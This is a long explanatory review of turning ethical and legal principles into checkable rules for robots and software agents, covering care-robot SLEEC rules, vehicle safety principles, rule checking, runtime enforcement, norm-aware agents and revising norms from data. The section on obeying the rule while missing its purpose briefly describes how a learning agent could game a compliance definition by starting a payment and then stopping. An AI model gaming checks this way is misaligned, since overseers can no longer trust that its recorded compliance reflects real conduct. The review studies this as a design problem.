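The law firm Stewarts wanted firmer wording in the draft principles. Clinch and Chamberlayne explain in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that the firm proposed requiring vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, not just to seek to minimise it. The firm also thought that being "considerate" around vulnerable people sounded weaker than the careful and competent standard. These changes would make the duties stricter but not much more specific, since a developer would still have to work out which steps to take.

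In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the Department said it planned to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, subject to the outcome of the consultation. Parliament must approve the statement before it takes effect. MPs debated the regulation of driverless vehicles on 25 November 2026, and the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that monitoring would continue once the vehicles were on the road. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports the Institute of the Motor Industry's objection that the draft contains no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. If a garage recalibrates a distance sensor badly, the car can misjudge a gap even when its formula is correct.

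## How do people derive rules from principles and check them?

Britain's draft principles leave each developer to work out what "considerate" driving or "safe margins" involve. Developers of care robots have to do the same for principles such as privacy and autonomy. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) set out a procedure for turning such principles into rules in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. They call the results SLEEC rules because the norms behind them are social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. The people who write the rules have to supply the empathy, since Townsend and colleagues don't expect anyone to build it into the machine.

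Their example is a robot that helps people get dressed at home. It has cameras, a voice interface and a link to the home automation system, so it can also open and close the curtains. The procedure has five stages:

1. Identify the principles that matter in this setting. Townsend and colleagues start from seven duties that the philosopher W. D. Ross listed, such as avoiding harm, and add others from laws, professional codes and cultural sources. They don't rank them.
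2. Find a practical stand-in, or proxy, for each principle and link it to something the robot can do. For example, obtaining consent is a proxy for respecting autonomy, and the robot can ask for consent aloud. Each link suggests a preliminary rule.
3. Ask stakeholders, including users, carers, lawyers and engineers, how following the rule might harm another principle.
4. If two principles conflict, decide which matters more in that situation.
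5. Add an exception that reflects the decision, and take the new version back to stage 3. Stop when nobody raises a further concern.

The robot's rules and abilities can affect each other. A rule about facial expressions is useless if the robot can't recognise them, so the designers must either drop the rule or add the ability. An ability can also create a concern. For instance, a motion sensor that uses a camera threatens privacy more than one that uses infrared.

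### The curtain rule

Respect for autonomy suggests that the robot should do as the user says, which gives the preliminary rule that it opens the curtains when the user asks. But the user may be half-dressed, and then opening the curtains would compromise their privacy. An exception therefore requires the robot to keep the curtains closed and explain why. This version has a problem too, because a refusal could harm a user who is already highly distressed. With a second exception for this case, the rule has three possible outcomes:

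| The user has asked and is | The robot |
|---|---|
| Dressed | Opens the curtains |
| Undressed but not highly distressed | Keeps them closed and explains why |
| Undressed and highly distressed | Opens the curtains |

Townsend and colleagues don't claim that such rules capture a whole principle. The curtain rule protects the user from people outside the window, but not from the robot's own cameras, which need a separate rule. Townsend and colleagues also accept that nobody could list every exception in advance, and they call their procedure a proof of concept that leaves aside many practical difficulties.

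### What "unless" means

Before a program can use the curtain rule, someone has to decide what "unless" means. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) conclude that "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means only that Ana attends if she isn't in Rome. The sentence also seems to imply that she won't attend if she is in Rome, but the speaker could add, without contradiction, that she may join remotely from there.

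On this reading, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" doesn't settle what to do when the user is undressed. The words "in which case" fill the gap. If $\phi$ is the normal response, $\psi$ the exception and $\chi$ the response to the exception, then

$$\phi \text{ unless } \psi \text{, in which case } \chi \;\equiv\; (\neg\psi\rightarrow\phi)\land(\psi\rightarrow\chi)$$

For the curtain rule, let $a$ mean that the user asks, $d$ that the user is dressed and $h$ that the user is highly distressed. Let $o$ be the obligation to open the curtains, $n$ the obligation not to open them and $s$ the obligation to explain. The rule becomes

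$$(a\land d\rightarrow o)\;\land\;(a\land\neg d\land\neg h\rightarrow n\land s)\;\land\;(a\land\neg d\land h\rightarrow o)$$

Ordinary reasoning software can work out the robot's duties from this formula. Because Troquard and colleagues use classical logic instead of defeasible rules, a program with no information about whether a calm user is dressed can't derive anything about the curtains. Reasoning with many rules can also be slow. Deciding whether an obligation follows from a set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

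A chain of exceptions is ambiguous in another way, because the second exception could qualify only the first exception or the whole rule. Troquard and colleagues choose the first reading, under which a later exception applies only if all the earlier ones do, and mention the second as a possible alternative. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, follow Troquard and colleagues. But Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply the outermost exception whose condition is true, even if the inner ones' conditions are false.

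The choice makes no difference to the curtains, because a user who is both dressed and highly distressed gets them opened either way. It does matter for one of De Sanctis and colleagues' own rules, which governs a robot that coaches diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. If the patient isn't exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions, in this order:

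- If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do.
- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The two readings of "unless" give different results for a patient who completes every repetition and hurts a knee:

| Patient | Later exceptions depend on earlier ones | Outermost true exception applies |
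|---|---|---|
| Stopped early, has had encouragement, has hurt a knee | Robot alerts a nurse | Robot alerts a nurse |
| Did every repetition, has hurt a knee | Robot shows the next exercise | Robot alerts a nurse |

De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot wouldn't interrupt a session when a patient merely lacked motivation. They expect the robot's main program, outside the SLEEC rules, to deal with severe physical problems, so the injured patient in the second row depends on somebody having programmed that response separately. Their mealtime rule has a similar gap. Its exception for patients at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) applies, on their reading, only to patients in REM sleep.

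*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) avoids the word "unless". In its version, the robot opens the curtains if the user is dressed. If the user isn't dressed, the robot keeps them closed if the user isn't highly distressed, and otherwise opens them. This agrees with Troquard and colleagues' formula about when to open the curtains, but leaves out the explanation to the user.

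Their general template is less safe. It turns "when $c_0$ then $a_0$, unless $c_1$ in which case $a_1$" into "if $c_0$ then $a_0$, else if $c_1$ then $a_1$". Copying the original curtain rule's conditions into this template would give "if the user asks, open the curtains; otherwise, if the user is undressed, keep them closed". The robot would open the curtains for any undressed user who asked. Assadi and Inverardi's own version works because they changed the first condition from "the user asks" to "the user is dressed".

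### Checking the rules against one another

As with other formal norms, software can look for faults in SLEEC rules. In the language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, a rule has a triggering event, a response and, optionally, further conditions, a time limit and exceptions. They illustrate it with a prototype robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments, which helps to cook pasta and can call for help. Two of its rules concern emergencies:

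- **R2**: when the smoke alarm goes off, call emergency support within two minutes.
- **R3**: when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person doesn't assent, in which case don't call for four minutes.

The software can detect four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | No robot could always obey both rules | R2 and R3, if there is a fire soon after a fall |
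| Redundancy | Obeying one rule always means obeying the other | "Call within two minutes" and "call within five minutes" of the same alarm |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow behaviour that they should prevent | Nothing stops the robot from sending the support team video of an undressed user |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules rule out something the robot is there to do | R3, if the person on the floor is unconscious |

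Calinescu and colleagues describe two methods for checking rules. The first translates the rules into a process algebra, a notation for sequences of events, and uses a model checker to search each pair for conflicts and redundancies. The second translates the whole set into logic and tests whether all the rules can be satisfied together, so it can find faults that don't show up in any pair. Suppose one rule requires a call within two minutes of an alarm, another forbids calls during the first minute and a third forbids them during the second. A robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three.

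R2 and R3 conflict if, for example, a user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. R2 requires the robot to call by the third minute after the fall, while R3 forbids it from calling until the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening R3's ban to one minute, which always leaves the robot time to obey R2.

R3 is over-restrictive because it treats an unconscious person, who can't assent to anything, like someone who has refused. The repair limits the ban to responsive people. The robot then needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the person answers. Checking for conflicts between rules would not have revealed this fault, because R3 doesn't contradict any other rule about falls.

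Software can also check a robot's design against its rules. Calinescu and colleagues consider a design in which the robot finishes its current task before it deals with an emergency. The checker produces a sequence of events in which somebody falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot calls for help after five minutes when the limit is four. The engineers can then see which part of the design to change.

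### Enforcing the rules at run time

A check before deployment covers a model of the robot. De Sanctis and colleagues add a separate program, the enforcer, which applies the rules while the robot is working:

1. A monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions that the rules mention. For example, a temperature of 26°C or more makes the room "too warm".
2. The enforcer evaluates the rules and lists the obligations that follow.
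3. An executor turns each obligation into tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned.

Because the rules are separate from the robot's own software, designers can change them without rewriting it, even while the robot is running.

De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for the rehabilitation robot and tested the enforcer on 750 simulated cases with randomly chosen conditions. It produced the expected obligations in every case. The average delay was 76.1 milliseconds and the longest was 104 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds on average, so most of the delay came from the rest of the system.

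They also tried 110 artificial sets of rules, the largest with 1,200 clauses, counting each basic rule and each exception as one clause. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses would roughly quadruple the time. This isn't yet a practical obstacle, since an artificial set about as large as a published set of 39 rules for a self-driving car took about 15 milliseconds to evaluate.

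The tests simulated the robot's perception and actions, so they did not check whether a camera can recognise that a patient has stopped exercising. De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated the exercise rule on a humanoid robot called ARI, but that prototype doesn't yet handle time limits such as the one-minute rest.

The perfect score should be interpreted carefully, because the expected answers came from the same rules and the same reading of "unless" that the enforcer used. If a patient had done every repetition and hurt a knee, showing the next exercise would have counted as correct. Another published rule seems to contain a mistake. The robot is supposed to ask a patient who values privacy for permission to keep the door open when the room is too warm, but under a further exception, it must do nothing if it hasn't asked. Read literally, the rule prevents the robot from ever asking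 for the first time. Tests can't reveal such a mistake if their expected answers come from the rule's wording.

### Degrees of dress and distress

The monitor has to decide whether a user is "undressed" or "highly distressed", although both are matters of degree. Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

To define when someone is dressed, the user gives each type of garment a score and sets a threshold. In one example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a dress 1 and a hat 0.1, and the threshold is 0.8. The robot adds the scores, so someone in a T-shirt and trousers reaches 0.9 and counts as dressed. It adds the same score only once, so several pairs of socks can't reach the threshold.

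For distress, the program uses age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each has three labels, such as low, medium and high, and a reading can partly fit two labels at once. Four inputs with three labels each give $3^4=81$ combinations. (Assadi and Inverardi's figure of 243 rules also counts the three possible outputs.) A rule assigns each combination a distress level $D_i$ of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The weight $w_i$ of a rule is the degree to which its worst-fitting input matches, and the overall score is the weighted average:

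$$D^*=\frac{\sum_i w_i D_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If rules for medium distress have 55 per cent of the weight and rules for high distress 45 per cent, the score is $0.55\times0.5+0.45\times0.8=0.635$. This matches the score in Assadi and Inverardi's worked case, though they don't show how they calculated theirs. The score exceeds their threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even though the user is undressed. They report no measurements of how well the method recognises distress.

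The final decision is still all or nothing, since the curtains open at a score of 0.61 and stay closed at 0.59. The threshold also sets the balance between privacy and the user's other interests. Assadi and Inverardi chose 0.6 because they consider scores above that to be dominated by high distress. But their formula can give 0.6 when medium distress has twice the weight of high distress.

The labels involve judgements too. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate between 90 and 153 beats a minute is "medium", and only a rate above 180 is fully "high". These numbers match a common guideline for exercise, which takes 220 minus a person's age as the maximum heart rate and recommends training at 50 to 85 per cent of it. The ranges may be right for exercise, but the rule is about distress, and a 40-year-old panicking in bed with a heart rate of 130 would get only a "medium" reading.

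### Consistency and faithfulness

If a set of rules passes a check for conflicts, a robot can obey them all together, but they may still be unfaithful to the principles they came from. For example, "open the curtains whenever the user asks" and "never open the curtains" are each consistent on their own, but the first ignores privacy and the second ignores autonomy.

The check for insufficiency comes closest to testing faithfulness, because it compares the rules with a list of things the robot must not do. But people have to write this list, so if nobody has thought of the robot filming an undressed user, the software won't find that the rules allow it. The check for over-restrictiveness similarly depends on a list of things the robot must still be able to do.

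Even when the software finds a real fault, there may be several ways to repair it. Shortening R3's ban to one minute removes the conflict with the smoke alarm, but it also affects people who fall when there is no fire. After a minute, the rules no longer forbid the robot to call for help against their wishes. An exception for fires would also remove the conflict, letting the robot call immediately if there was a fire and keeping the longer ban otherwise. Calinescu and colleagues' description of the working robot gives the smoke alarm such priority, although their revised R3 doesn't mention it. Both repairs would pass the software's checks, so somebody has to decide how long the robot should respect a refusal.

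One way to test a rule's faithfulness is to show people what the robot would do in particular cases, without showing them the rule. For example, a nurse who doesn't understand the logic of "unless" can still object when a robot shows the next exercise to a patient with an injured knee.

### Whose reading prevails

Stakeholders may not agree on what a principle requires. Townsend and colleagues regard dialogue as the source of the rules' legitimacy, but don't promise that it will produce agreement. It may reveal deeper disagreement than anyone expected. They suggest using the points people agree on to define what is still in dispute, and adopting a policy for how to proceed if the dispute can't be resolved. They don't specify who should set that policy.

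Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, discuss a robot whose user refuses medication. Respecting the refusal protects the user's autonomy, but giving the medicine may prevent harm, and which matters more depends partly on how urgent the medicine is. In their approach, human stakeholders make the choice beforehand and the robot only carries it out. Townsend and colleagues do not claim that the choice is morally correct.

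Townsend and colleagues propose making the process fairer with the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". The stakeholders imagine that they don't know their own position in society, so they can't favour themselves. Townsend and colleagues cite experiments in which people behind such a veil were more likely to choose principles that favour the worst-off. This could stop a care company from choosing whatever is cheapest for it. The veil is less helpful when people disagree about what is good for the same person. Two people could both imagine being the patient and still disagree about whether the robot should respect the refusal or insist.

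De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academic experts, all of whom had published on SLEEC methods, and the experts disagreed about one of the team's rules. The rule lets the robot share a patient's data unless the patient hasn't consented or the person asking isn't authorised. The team had linked this exception to autonomy. One expert argued that it reflects a legal requirement instead, while two others thought it did protect autonomy. The team sided with the first expert and removed the link.

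This decision did not change the robot's behaviour, but the link records why the exception exists, which could matter when someone revises the rule. If the exception exists to comply with the law, a change in the law may be reason enough to drop it, but if it exists to protect the patient's autonomy, the patient should have a say. The interviews included no patients or nurses, and the authors made the final decision on every change.

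Users can settle some disagreements themselves. In Assadi and Inverardi's version of the curtain rule, each user decides what counts as being dressed, so two residents of the same care home can have different standards. This works because the rule mainly protects the person who sets the standard. Letting one user decide would not resolve a dispute about sharing images of a room that two people occupy, because that choice would also determine the other person's privacy.

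Calinescu and colleagues accept that a disagreement may be impossible to resolve and the developers may then have to cancel the robot. They consider this a good outcome because it prevents them from releasing a robot that could violate people's norms. But cancelling the robot also decides the dispute in favour of whoever objected most firmly, and a person who wanted help with dressing has to manage without it.

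## How do agents comply with norms, and how is compliance detected?

Even a rule that everyone accepts needs some means of making agents follow it. A school that forbids parking at its gate can regiment the rule with a barrier that blocks parking, or enforce it by having a warden fine anyone who parks there.

The barrier works without anyone watching it. But it also keeps out ambulances, as the bollards in the park do, and the school can only put one up if it controls the road. Alechina and colleagues describe similar measures in software. A designer can build a norm into the agents' decision-making so that they never choose a forbidden action, or the environment can ignore forbidden actions or undo their effects, for example by refusing to pass on a message. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that regimentation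 is particularly difficult in an open system, where agents come and go and the designer doesn't know how they work inside. Physical effects, such as those of a collision, are also hard to undo.

A fine lets drivers stop at the gate in an emergency, but it deters parking there only if the warden sees violations and drivers mind paying. Suppose a driver would pay €10 to avoid the walk from the nearest legal space. If the fine is €80 and the warden catches one driver in ten, parking at the gate costs €8 on average, so a driver who cares only about money will park there. The school could raise the fine above €100 or pay for more patrols.

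### How a norm enters a decision

An agent can use a norm as a filter, discarding every plan that would violate it and choosing among the rest. This is simple, but the agent is stuck if no plan is left.

An agent can also treat compliance as a goal that competes with its other goals. *Normative KGP Agents* does this by extending a model in which agents have knowledge, goals and plans. The programmer writes a theory of priorities and preferences, which the agent uses to decide whether to commit to a personal goal or one that comes from a norm. Different priorities produce different characters, such as an agent that puts its duties first and one that attends to them only when there is nothing it would rather do.

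A third method is for the agent to treat the expected sanction as a disadvantage of breaking the norm, as the driver at the school gate does. The agent can then compare any norm with any goal, but it has no reason to comply when nobody is watching.

Agents that learn by trial and error can learn to follow norms through rewards. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) checks a learning agent's behaviour against the norms of an institution, such as a shop, and turns the result into a reward. This check can run while the agent is still acting, so the agent gets feedback before it finishes. The norms refer to roles such as "buyer", so the agent can apply what it has learned in one shop to another.

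### A norm-aware agent at work

Alechina, Dastani and Logan's language N-2APL, from *Programming norm-aware agents* (2012), adds norms, sanctions and deadlines to 2APL, the BDI language that Dignum compared with social practices. In simplified form, an N-2APL agent deliberates like this:

1. It collects its goals and the norms that apply to it. Each goal has a priority, and each norm has a priority that depends on how bad its sanction is.
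2. It finds plans for its goals and obligations and looks up how long each plan takes.
3. It goes through the goals and norms in order, starting with the highest priority.
4. For a goal or obligation, it schedules a plan if it can finish by the deadline without upsetting the plans already on the schedule or violating a prohibition it has already accepted. Otherwise, it drops the goal or obligation.
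5. It accepts a prohibition if no plan on the schedule violates it. Otherwise, it keeps the plan and puts up with the sanction.
6. It carries out the schedule and deliberates again when its goals or norms change.

Suppose such an agent plans a courier's morning. At 9:00, the courier has medicine due by 9:30 at a clinic beside the school. Parking at the school gate would get it there by 9:20, and parking legally would get it there by 9:35. If the delivery has a higher priority than the parking ban, the agent schedules the stop at the gate and accepts the fine. If the ban has a higher priority, the agent drops the delivery because parking legally would miss the deadline, even though the clinic would rather have the medicine five minutes late than not at all.

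The agent will consider a late delivery only if the programmer adds another obligation, such as delivering by 10:00 if the courier misses the first deadline. Even then, it compares only priorities. An agent that counts expected sanctions would need prices and probabilities. Suppose the clinic charges €30 for a late delivery and the parking fine is €50:

| Courier's choice | Cost if the chance of a fine is 40% | Cost if the chance of a fine is 70% |
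|---|---|---|
| Park legally and deliver late | €30 | €30 |
| Park at the gate and deliver on time | €20 | €35 |

This agent violates the ban if the chance of a fine is below 60 per cent and delivers late if it is higher. With N-2APL's priorities, the programmer does not have to estimate these figures, but the priorities are crude. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* notes that in N-2APL one higher priority outweighs any number of lower ones. If the parking ban ranks above parcels, the agent will miss ten parcel deadlines to avoid one fine. The language also assumes that the agent knows exactly how long each plan takes, which is rarely true in traffic. A later language, N-Jason, adds deadlines and priorities to Jason, the platform that Cranefield and Dignum used for their care robot.

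### Duties that arise from a violation

The duty to deliver by 10:00 arises only because the courier has failed to deliver by 9:30. Many duties arise from such failures, including duties to pay fines, apologise and repair damage, but standard deontic logic handles them badly. In that logic, $O(A)$ is true if $A$ holds in every ideal situation, where nobody neglects a duty. There is always at least one ideal situation, so $O(A)$ and $O(\neg A)$ can't both be true.

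The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed the problem in 1963 with a man whose neighbours need his help. Let $g$ mean that he goes to them and $t$ that he tells them he is coming:

1. He ought to go: $O(g)$.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: $O(g\rightarrow t)$.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: $\neg g\rightarrow O(\neg t)$.
4. He doesn't go: $\neg g$.

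In ordinary language, these sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. But in standard deontic logic, sentences 1 and 2 imply $O(t)$, because in every ideal situation he goes, and if he goes, he tells his neighbours. Sentences 3 and 4 imply $O(\neg t)$, which contradicts $O(t)$.

Rewriting sentence 3 as $O(\neg g\rightarrow\neg t)$ removes the contradiction, but the sentence then follows from sentence 1. By sentence 1, he goes in every ideal situation, so any claim about ideal situations in which he doesn't go is trivially true. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if he doesn't go, he robs them. Rewriting sentence 2 as $g\rightarrow O(t)$ also removes the contradiction, but the sentence then follows from sentence 4, because he doesn't go.

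The logic fails because it only separates ideal situations from all the others. Once the man has stayed at home, he needs to know which of the remaining situations is least bad. Logicians can solve this by ranking the situations. The best is that he goes and tells his neighbours that he's coming, staying at home without telling them is worse, and staying at home after promising to come is worse still. His duty if he doesn't go is then to do what he does in the best situations in which he doesn't go.

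Norms with activation conditions avoid the contradiction more simply. If the man doesn't go, a program records a violation of the duty to go and activates the duty not to tell his neighbours he is coming. The duty to tell them never becomes active. This works well for fines, because the violation comes before the duty to pay, but less well for Chisholm's man, who has to decide whether to tell his neighbours before anyone knows whether he will go. An agent in his position could use its own intention as the condition, but the programmer must make sure that intending to stay at home doesn't cancel the duty to go.

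### How a monitor judges a journey

To impose a sanction, somebody has to detect the violation. Dell'Anna and colleagues use the example of a motorway norm that forbids a car to exceed 70 km/h from the time it enters the second kilometre until it reaches the seventh. A monitor can check a recorded journey in one pass, remembering only whether the norm is in force. Here is an invented journey:

| Kilometre | Top speed | Norm in force? | Result |
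|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 km/h | No | – |
| 2 | 68 km/h | Yes | No violation |
| 3 | 66 km/h | Yes | No violation |
| 4 | 74 km/h | Yes | Violation |
| 5 | 69 km/h | Yes | No violation |
| 6 | 70 km/h | Yes | No violation |
| 7 | 110 km/h | No | – |

The time this takes grows in proportion to the length of the record. Under Dell'Anna and colleagues' definition, the whole journey violates the norm, just as it would if the car had broken the limit in all five kilometres.

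With some norms, an agent may have neither violated nor fulfilled the norm, so Tomic and colleagues add a neutral verdict. For instance, a norm may require a buyer to collect the goods before paying. A buyer who pays first has violated it, one who collects the goods and then pays has fulfilled it, and one who is still looking around has done neither.

### When the monitor can't see everything

According to Alechina and colleagues, a system can only impose sanctions if it can observe violations. A traffic authority, for example, can only fine drivers for speeding if it can measure their speed. In practice, monitors often detect only part of what happens, and the effect depends on which part they miss. If the monitor of the motorway norm doesn't detect the car entering the second kilometre, it never applies the norm. If it misses the burst of speed in the fourth kilometre, it finds no violation.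 Either way, the driver escapes a fine. But if it misses the car reaching the seventh kilometre, it treats the norm as still in force and wrongly reports the driver for doing 110.

A monitor can sometimes infer a violation it didn't observe. The restricted stretch is five kilometres long, and covering it at the 70 km/h limit takes about 257 seconds. If cameras at each end show that a car took 240 seconds, it must have broken the limit somewhere. A time of 280 seconds doesn't prove that the driver complied, because the car may have sped along one part and gone slowly along another. The monitor should report that it found no violation, rather than certify the journey as compliant.

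Even a fairly accurate monitor can report many innocent drivers if violations are rare. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 drivers break the limit, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of them but also reports 2 per cent of the others. It will report 45 guilty drivers and 19 innocent ones, so about 30 per cent of its reports will be wrong.

This is a reason to hear from an agent before punishing it. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) want software agents to be able to account to one another for what they have done. They draw on public administration research that divides the process into three phases. An agent first reports on its conduct, then answers questions and defends itself, and finally receives a judgement. The courier could explain that no legal space was close enough to deliver the medicine on time. The outcome may be compensation, a correction of the failure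 or a change that prevents it from happening again, instead of a sanction.

Cranefield and Oren's research agenda leaves many details open. An agent that may have to account for its actions needs to decide in advance which records to keep. It could also lie, so the agent judging it needs some independent evidence. People who expect to answer for their decisions tend to become more cautious, but Cranefield and Oren think rational agents that can reason about accountability should not have this problem. This seems optimistic, because an agent that wants to avoid sanctions also has a reason to prefer whatever is easiest to defend.

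### Obeying the rule and missing its purpose

A monitor checks whether an agent follows the concrete rule derived from an abstract norm, so an agent can have a clean record without serving the norm's purpose. For example, a hospital may have a signed form 32 from a donor who couldn't read it, and a self-driving car can keep a mathematically safe distance and still frighten the driver in front.

Agents can also exploit how a rule defines compliance. Tomic and colleagues' basic "must" only requires an agent to activate the right behaviour once, so a robot that starts paying and then stops has met its duty to pay. An agent rewarded for meeting the duty could learn to do this. Tomic and colleagues mention a stricter definition that requires the behaviour to succeed, but the designer has to recognise that it is needed.

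Designers often can't avoid the problem by making the purpose itself the norm. Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that "not colliding" isn't fully under a driver's control, since it also depends on other drivers and the weather. A traffic authority therefore regulates speed or distance and hopes that fewer collisions will follow. Suppose it limits speed to 90 km/h because it wants journeys that are both quick and low in emissions. There are four possible combinations of compliance and outcome:

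| | Quick, low-emission journey | Slow or high-emission journey |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the limit | A car drives steadily at 85 km/h | A truck accelerates hard up to 85 km/h |
| Breaks the limit | A car drives steadily at 95 km/h | A truck drives as fast as it can |

The norm gives the right result for the steady driver at 85 and the speeding truck, but it is too weak for the truck that accelerates hard and too strict for the car at 95. Counting the journeys in each cell shows how well the norm fits its purpose, which compliance checks alone can't show.

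### Revising norms from data

A system can use this mismatch to improve its norms. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) outlines a loop in which a program monitors the agents, evaluates their behaviour against the norms and the system's objectives, and decides whether to revise the norms.

A system that enforces norms can change the sanction for breaking them. In *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019) used a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, to learn how obeying a norm relates to achieving the system's objectives. Their program then adjusted the sanction. In a traffic simulator, it settled on a sanction faster than methods that didn't use this information. They developed the idea further in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. The approach requires some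 knowledge of the agents' preferences, and changing the sanction doesn't help if the norm forbids the wrong thing.

Dell'Anna, Dastani, Dalpiaz, Alechina and Logan (2022) present a method for revising the norm itself. It starts with recorded journeys that a person or another program has labelled good or bad. Ideally, every good journey would obey the norm and every bad one would violate it. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) defines the task of finding such a norm. Even deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Dell'Anna and colleagues therefore try to improve the norm without requiring it to be perfect.

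Their program can change the norm's condition, its prohibited state and its deadline. It takes the material for these changes from the recorded journeys, such as the speeds that vehicles actually reached:

| Part of the norm | To forbid less | To forbid more |
|---|---|---|
| Condition: a car enters the second kilometre | Apply it only to cars already doing over 50 km/h | Apply it to trucks too |
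| Prohibited state: above 70 km/h | Raise the limit to 80 | Lower the limit to 60 |
| Deadline: the seventh kilometre | End it at the fifth | End it at the ninth |

Dell'Anna and colleagues call these changes weakening and strengthening. A third type of revision, alteration, can combine the two, for example by lowering the limit but ending it sooner. The program generates many candidates and picks the one that classifies the largest share of journeys correctly.

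They tested the method in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on ten kilometres of motorway with equal numbers of cars and trucks on average. Three-quarters of the drivers always obeyed the norm and the rest ignored it. A journey was good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions never reached 100 grams a second. The revision program received only the labels, without these criteria. Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each with 1,500 vehicles and a randomly chosen speed norm. The original norms had an average accuracy of 54 per cent, and the revised norms scored as follows:

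| Type of revision | Candidate chosen at random | Most accurate candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening | 52% | 56% |
| Strengthening | 51% | 75% |
| Alteration | 51% | 78% |

Weakening the original norms achieved little because only about 7 per cent of journeys violated them. The randomly chosen candidates were no better than the original norms, so the improvement came from measuring each candidate against the data.

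However, the original norms were a low starting point, hardly better than having no norm at all. On average, 52.5 per cent of the journeys were good, so a norm that nobody ever violated would have scored 52.5 per cent.

The gains were also much smaller on new data from simulations without any norm, where average accuracy rose only from 50 to 59 per cent and a quarter of the revised norms scored 38 per cent or less. When Dell'Anna and colleagues instead tested the revised norms on a quarter of the journeys held back from each original simulation, accuracy rose from 53 to 78 per cent. The revised norms therefore worked well for traffic under the old norm but much less well when drivers' behaviour changed. This is a serious limitation, because changing a norm is supposed to change how people drive.

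Dell'Anna and colleagues also studied how to revise two norms, adding one about the minimum distance between vehicles. When they chose the best version of each norm separately, the two norms gave opposite verdicts on about 326 of the 1,500 journeys in an average simulation. Choosing the versions jointly reduced this to about 126 but raised the number of journeys that both norms misjudged from about 224 to 372. The better approach depends on whether the system needs drivers to obey both norms or just one.

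All these figures measure how well a norm sorts past journeys. They don't show whether traffic would be quicker or cleaner if the authority enforced the revised norm. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of a very low speed limit that causes a traffic jam, so every driver obeys it and every journey is bad. With no violations to learn from, the program can only propose stricter norms, even though the authority may need to raise the limit. The researchers suggest collecting data under several norms, or none, before revising a norm.

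The program also assumes that the labels are correct, so anything the labels leave out is also missing from the revised norms. In the experiments, a journey was labelled good if it was quick and low in emissions. A journey in which the car tailgated for ten kilometres could therefore be labelled good, which would give the program a reason to permit tailgating.

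## How well do language models apply norms to situations?

Every method described so far requires somebody to write the norm in terms that a program can check. Even the program that revises speed limits needs a starting limit. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives, so a developer can give it a norm in ordinary language. Suppose a care robot runs on such a model, and its developer has instructed it to respect the user's privacy. A user in a dressing gown asks it to open the curtains. Nobody has written a rule on whether a dressing gown counts as being dressed, but the model will still respond, using whatever its training text contained about dressing gowns, windows and neighbours.

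This saves the designer from writing translation rules, but it leaves no rule to inspect when the robot gets it wrong. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe a similar trade-off between language models and older knowledge-based systems. Developers of the older systems could read and change each rule and trace how the program had used it, but the program failed on questions that its rules didn't cover. A language model can respond to almost any question, but its knowledge is spread over billions of numerical weights, and developers can't reliably change a single item. They can add a new fact to the prompt, but only for that session, or retrain the model, which is expensive. A care home could add "a dressing gown counts as dressed" to every prompt, but the model would still have to decide whether a towel counts.

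### Norms in stories and comic strips

An agent that is supposed to follow norms should be able to tell when somebody else follows or breaks one. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tests this ability with 30 short stories written by GPT-4o. The stories cover five norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a line, being punctual and offering one's seat to elderly people. Each norm has six stories. In two, somebody follows the norm, with or without praise. In three, somebody breaks it and gets away with it, receives gentle advice or is scolded. In the last, a bystander scolds the violator and also scolds the other bystanders for letting the violation pass.

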